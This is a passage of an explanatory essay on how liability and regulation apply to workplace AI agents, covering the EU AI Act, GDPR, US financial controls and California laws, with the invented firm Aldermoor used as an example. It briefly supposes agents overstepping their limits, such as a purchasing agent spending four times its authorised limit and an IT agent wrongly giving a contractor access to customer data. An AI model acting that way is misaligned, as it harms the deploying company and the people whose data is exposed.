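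These cases concern false statements, but an agent can also make payments, delete data and sign contracts. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it, like an employee who signs contracts. This could lead to different results than treating it as part of a website. Suppose Aldermoor forbids its purchasing agent to spend more than $10,000, but the agent orders $40,000 of parts. If an employee had placed the order, a court might ask whether the supplier had good reason to think the employee was authorized to do so. If the law treats the agent as part of Aldermoor's ordering software, the order is more simply Aldermoor's own.

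The most relevant American ruling came in early August 2026, in Amazon's case against Perplexity over Comet, an AI agent that shops for its users. A federal appeals court found that Amazon was unlikely to succeed with its claim under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a law against unauthorised access to computers. The court was reviewing a temporary order, which depends on how likely a claim is to succeed, and was not dividing up liability for harm. Vaughn's *The 9th Circuit’s Browser Analogy Leaves a Liability Vacuum* therefore goes too far in interpreting the ruling as making users liable instead of developers.

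Minnesota Lawyer's *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (2026) notes that the ruling also involved agents acting for human users. It is therefore a poor guide to an agent that starts work on its own. Law firms told Minnesota Lawyer that no court had yet considered how to establish intent when an AI program causes an intrusion.

### The vendor and the named owner

In a hypothetical case, Aldermoor's IT agent mistakes a customer list for an ordinary shared folder and gives a contractor access to it, and the contractor sells the data. According to Minnesota Lawyer, experts consider the company that created an agent the most obvious target for a civil lawsuit in the United States, but people may also be able to sue the company that deployed it or the company whose systems it breached. Aldermoor both deployed the agent and had its systems breached.

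The customers would probably find it easier to prove carelessness by Aldermoor, which gave the agent's account access to the list and wrote the agent's limits. To prove carelessness by the vendor, they would need evidence about the model, and the vendor holds that evidence. Aldermoor could try to recover its losses from the vendor, but only as far as their contract allows.

Aldermoor's inventory lists the IT manager as the agent's owner, so an investigator knows whom to question. The listing does not by itself make her liable to the customers, because employers generally answer to outsiders for their employees' carelessness at work. She may still lose her job over it.

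### Which internal decisions the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's AI Act sets detailed duties for systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists the uses that qualify, in eight areas including employment. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat this list as exhaustive, so a decision that matters greatly to a company can still fall outside it. Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) reports that the guidelines were still a draft in November.

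McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight* summarises the employment entry as covering recruitment, promotion, dismissal, worker evaluation, and task allocation based on "individual behaviour, traits or characteristics". The table applies the entry to invented examples at Aldermoor.

| Agent's decision | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a shared folder to an employee because of her role | Usually not | Routine IT access is not on the list |
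| Sends a network fault to the network team | Usually not | The choice depends on the fault, not on a worker |
| Gives the hardest tickets to whoever has closed similar ones fastest | Probably | It allocates tasks by individual behaviour |
| Scores service-desk staff on their work | Yes | It evaluates workers' performance |

A ticket-routing agent can move from the second row to the third without anyone changing its code. A manager might add an instruction to give network faults to Ravi because he is quick, or the agent might store a note about Ravi's speed and begin favouring him without being told to. The Commission bases classification on the purpose the provider defines, and it is unclear how that test applies to behaviour the agent develops in use. If Aldermoor gives a general-purpose agent a high-risk purpose, Article 25 can make the company its legal provider, with the heavier duties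 of a developer.

Adding a human approver does not change an agent's risk classification. The Commission would also assess several linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a company cannot avoid the classification by having one agent score employees and another assign the work. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that Article 6(3) exempts some systems that do narrow procedural tasks or improve work a person has already completed. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, and an agent that allocates work based on individual behaviour will usually do so.

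### What the Act lets an inspector demand

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the amended *Article 113* postpones them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, attributes the change to the burden created by late technical standards and delays in setting up national bodies.

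The Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use on that date unless their design changes significantly afterwards, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Aldermoor could therefore install in November 2027 an agent that allocates work by speed, and stay outside these rules until the agent's design changes significantly. A new model from the vendor may count as such a change.

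Once the rules apply, an inspector could ask for extensive evidence, but a company could supply all of it and still have a serious problem.

| Article | Main duty | What someone could demand | What a complete file may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | The system can record events automatically throughout its life | Logs, and proof that logging works | An old memory note that decided the case |
| 14 | People can understand, override and stop the system, and stay alert to automation bias | The design, instructions and stop function | Whether reviewers notice mistakes |
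| 26 | The company using the system assigns trained people to oversee it, keeps its logs and tells workers about it beforehand | Names, training records, logs and notices | Whether those people have enough time |
| 86 | A person whom a decision seriously harms can get an explanation of the AI's role and the decision's main elements | The explanation | Whether the stated reason caused the decision |

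Article 12 requires logs of events relevant to finding risks and monitoring the system, but it doesn't list the fields that workplace systems must record. It is therefore debatable whether a company must keep the agent's memory or the exact version of a document it read.

Under Article 26, a company must keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Microsoft's 180-day limit for records of other vendors' agents is a few days too short. Six months may also be too short for the employee concerned. Someone may suspect a pattern only after a year of being given dull work, and by then a company that keeps logs for only six months will have deleted half the evidence.

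The Digital Omnibus also weakened the Act's AI literacy duty, which covers ordinary systems too. Companies previously had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI literate, and now have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy. Legal 500's *AI In HR* still described the stricter version in November. Under the weaker duty, Aldermoor could cite staff attendance at a course as evidence of compliance, even if no one on the service desk could explain the access policy.

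### When a score is already a decision

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to many decisions about employees. Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for some contracts, decisions that a law authorises, and explicit consent. The obvious way to avoid the article is to have a person sign off on the decision.

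The EU's Court of Justice narrowed that loophole in its SCHUFA ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated a score for a woman whose loan application a bank then refused. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank relied heavily on it. Otherwise, the applicant would have had no recourse, because the agency denied making a decision and the bank could not explain the score.

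Suppose an agent at Aldermoor scores temporary workers, and a manager deciding whose contracts to renew follows the scores in 99 cases out of 100. By the reasoning in SCHUFA, the score itself may count as the decision, in which case Article 22 would apply despite her signature. This reading extends the ruling, which concerned two separate organisations. But European data protection authorities had already advised that human involvement must be meaningful and come from someone with the authority and competence to change the result.

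The 99% alone does not settle the matter, so an auditor should also ask what she looked at besides the score, how long she took and what happened when she disagreed. Aldermoor's log might look complete, with a name, a time and the word "approved" for every case, but contain none of this information. A worker can ask for meaningful information about the logic involved. Where an exception for a contract or consent permits the automation, the worker can also ask for a person to reconsider the decision.

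Article 22 would seldom apply to a decision on an access request. Wrongly refusing Priya access to the folder probably did not affect her seriously enough to qualify, unless she lost work or pay as a result. An employee whose ticket goes to the bottom of the queue would have an even weaker case.

### Financial controls in the United States

Routine access to finance systems matters much more in American financial law than in the AI Act. The Securities Exchange Act requires companies with publicly traded shares to keep controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions and access to assets follow management's "general or specific authorization". General authorisation resembles standing authority, so someone in management must have set the limits, but a person does not have to approve each payment.

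The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires management to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year. The chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports, and at larger companies outside auditors check management's assessment. If Aldermoor were such a company, an auditor could ask for the agent's limits, the request and approval for a grant of finance access, and evidence of separation of duties.

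If 1% of all access grants are wrong, an auditor's random sample of 25 has about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of containing no wrong grants. A wrong grant that is sampled may still pass if its file contains a request, an approval and a matching policy, because the agent may have misunderstood all three in the same way. The auditor would do better to compare everyone's current permissions with a list of forbidden combinations, which a conventional program can do without sampling.

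The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) also regulates brokerage firms. In its 2026 oversight report, FINRA warned that agents may act without a person checking, go beyond the authority their users intended, and take so many steps that firms cannot easily trace how they reached a result. It suggested that firms consider monitoring agents' access, tracking their actions and deciding where people should be involved. These are suggestions, but FINRA's existing supervision rules still apply when a firm uses AI.

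A FINRA examiner can demand a firm's written supervisory procedures and evidence that staff follow them. A supervisor's daily signature on an agent's log would look like such evidence even if the supervisor never opened the log.

### California's limits on automated dismissal

California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, is more specific about what a human reviewer must do. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies primarily on such a system, a person must corroborate the system's output, and the employer may not use output that the person finds inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that the law does not define "primarily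 relies".

The Act expressly excludes identity and access management tools, so it probably doesn't cover Aldermoor's access agent. The Act's rules on human review also don't apply to ticket routing. National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace* reports that a broader bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2025, would have covered job assignments.

Leaving out job assignments creates a gap in the review of dismissals. Suppose Aldermoor has a service desk in California and the agent keeps sending Dana the hardest tickets. She closes 20 a week while her colleagues close 35, and a scoring program ranks her last. A manager checks the records, confirms that she closed 20 and dismisses her.

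The law lets reviewers use the data behind the system's output as well as their own evidence, although TechRadar's *California Governor Gavin Newsom signs 'No Robo Bosses Act'* describes it as requiring them to provide their own. The figure of 20 is correct, so Aldermoor could present it as corroboration. The manager would find out that it was misleading only by checking how hard the tickets were.

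The employer must give Dana a notice stating that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the result. The notice must also include a contact and a statement that the employer may not retaliate. Dana can ask for a description of her own data. The employer doesn't have to explain in either document how much each item counted, and a description limited to her data may leave out her colleagues' easier tickets.

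The Act's rule on proof may help her more. Once someone shows that the employer used an automated system for the decision, the employer must prove that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. An investigator could therefore press Aldermoor for the reviewer's evidence. The civil penalty is only $500 per violation, although public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages. The Act creates no separate right for employees to sue, but National Law Review expects that some may try to sue under another California statute.

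Another new California law, SB 951, expands the notices that employers must already give before mass layoffs. From January 2027, if automation wholly or substantially causes the layoffs, the notice must list the affected occupations, the job functions being automated and the type of technology. These notices would provide a dated record of which work was automated, but not of what the departing employees knew.

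### Duties on the companies that build the models

Some recent AI safety laws apply to developers of frontier models (the most advanced general-purpose models), not to businesses that buy agents. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish their approach to catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents to the state. *The California tech bills passed in session's final hours*, from the California State Senate, distinguishes SB 53's aim of preventing catastrophic harm from the employment rules in SB 947. Illinois's SB 315 also targets frontier developers.

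An auditor at Aldermoor could read what its vendor has published under SB 53, but could not use that law to demand the log of an access decision. A developer could comply fully while its customers gave their agents far too much access. The two kinds of duty overlap where a frontier developer uses its own models internally, because SB 53 also requires large developers to summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from such use, though wrongly granting someone access to payroll would fall far below that threshold.

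The White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker source of evidence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company agreed to take responsibility for the safety of their own AI. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and gives a customer no legal right to see an audit, although TechRadar quotes a description of it as "morally binding".

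Aldermoor would have to get such rights through its contract with the vendor. The contract could require the vendor to keep complete logs for more than six months, give notice before changing the model, and let an investigator rerun disputed decisions on the old version.
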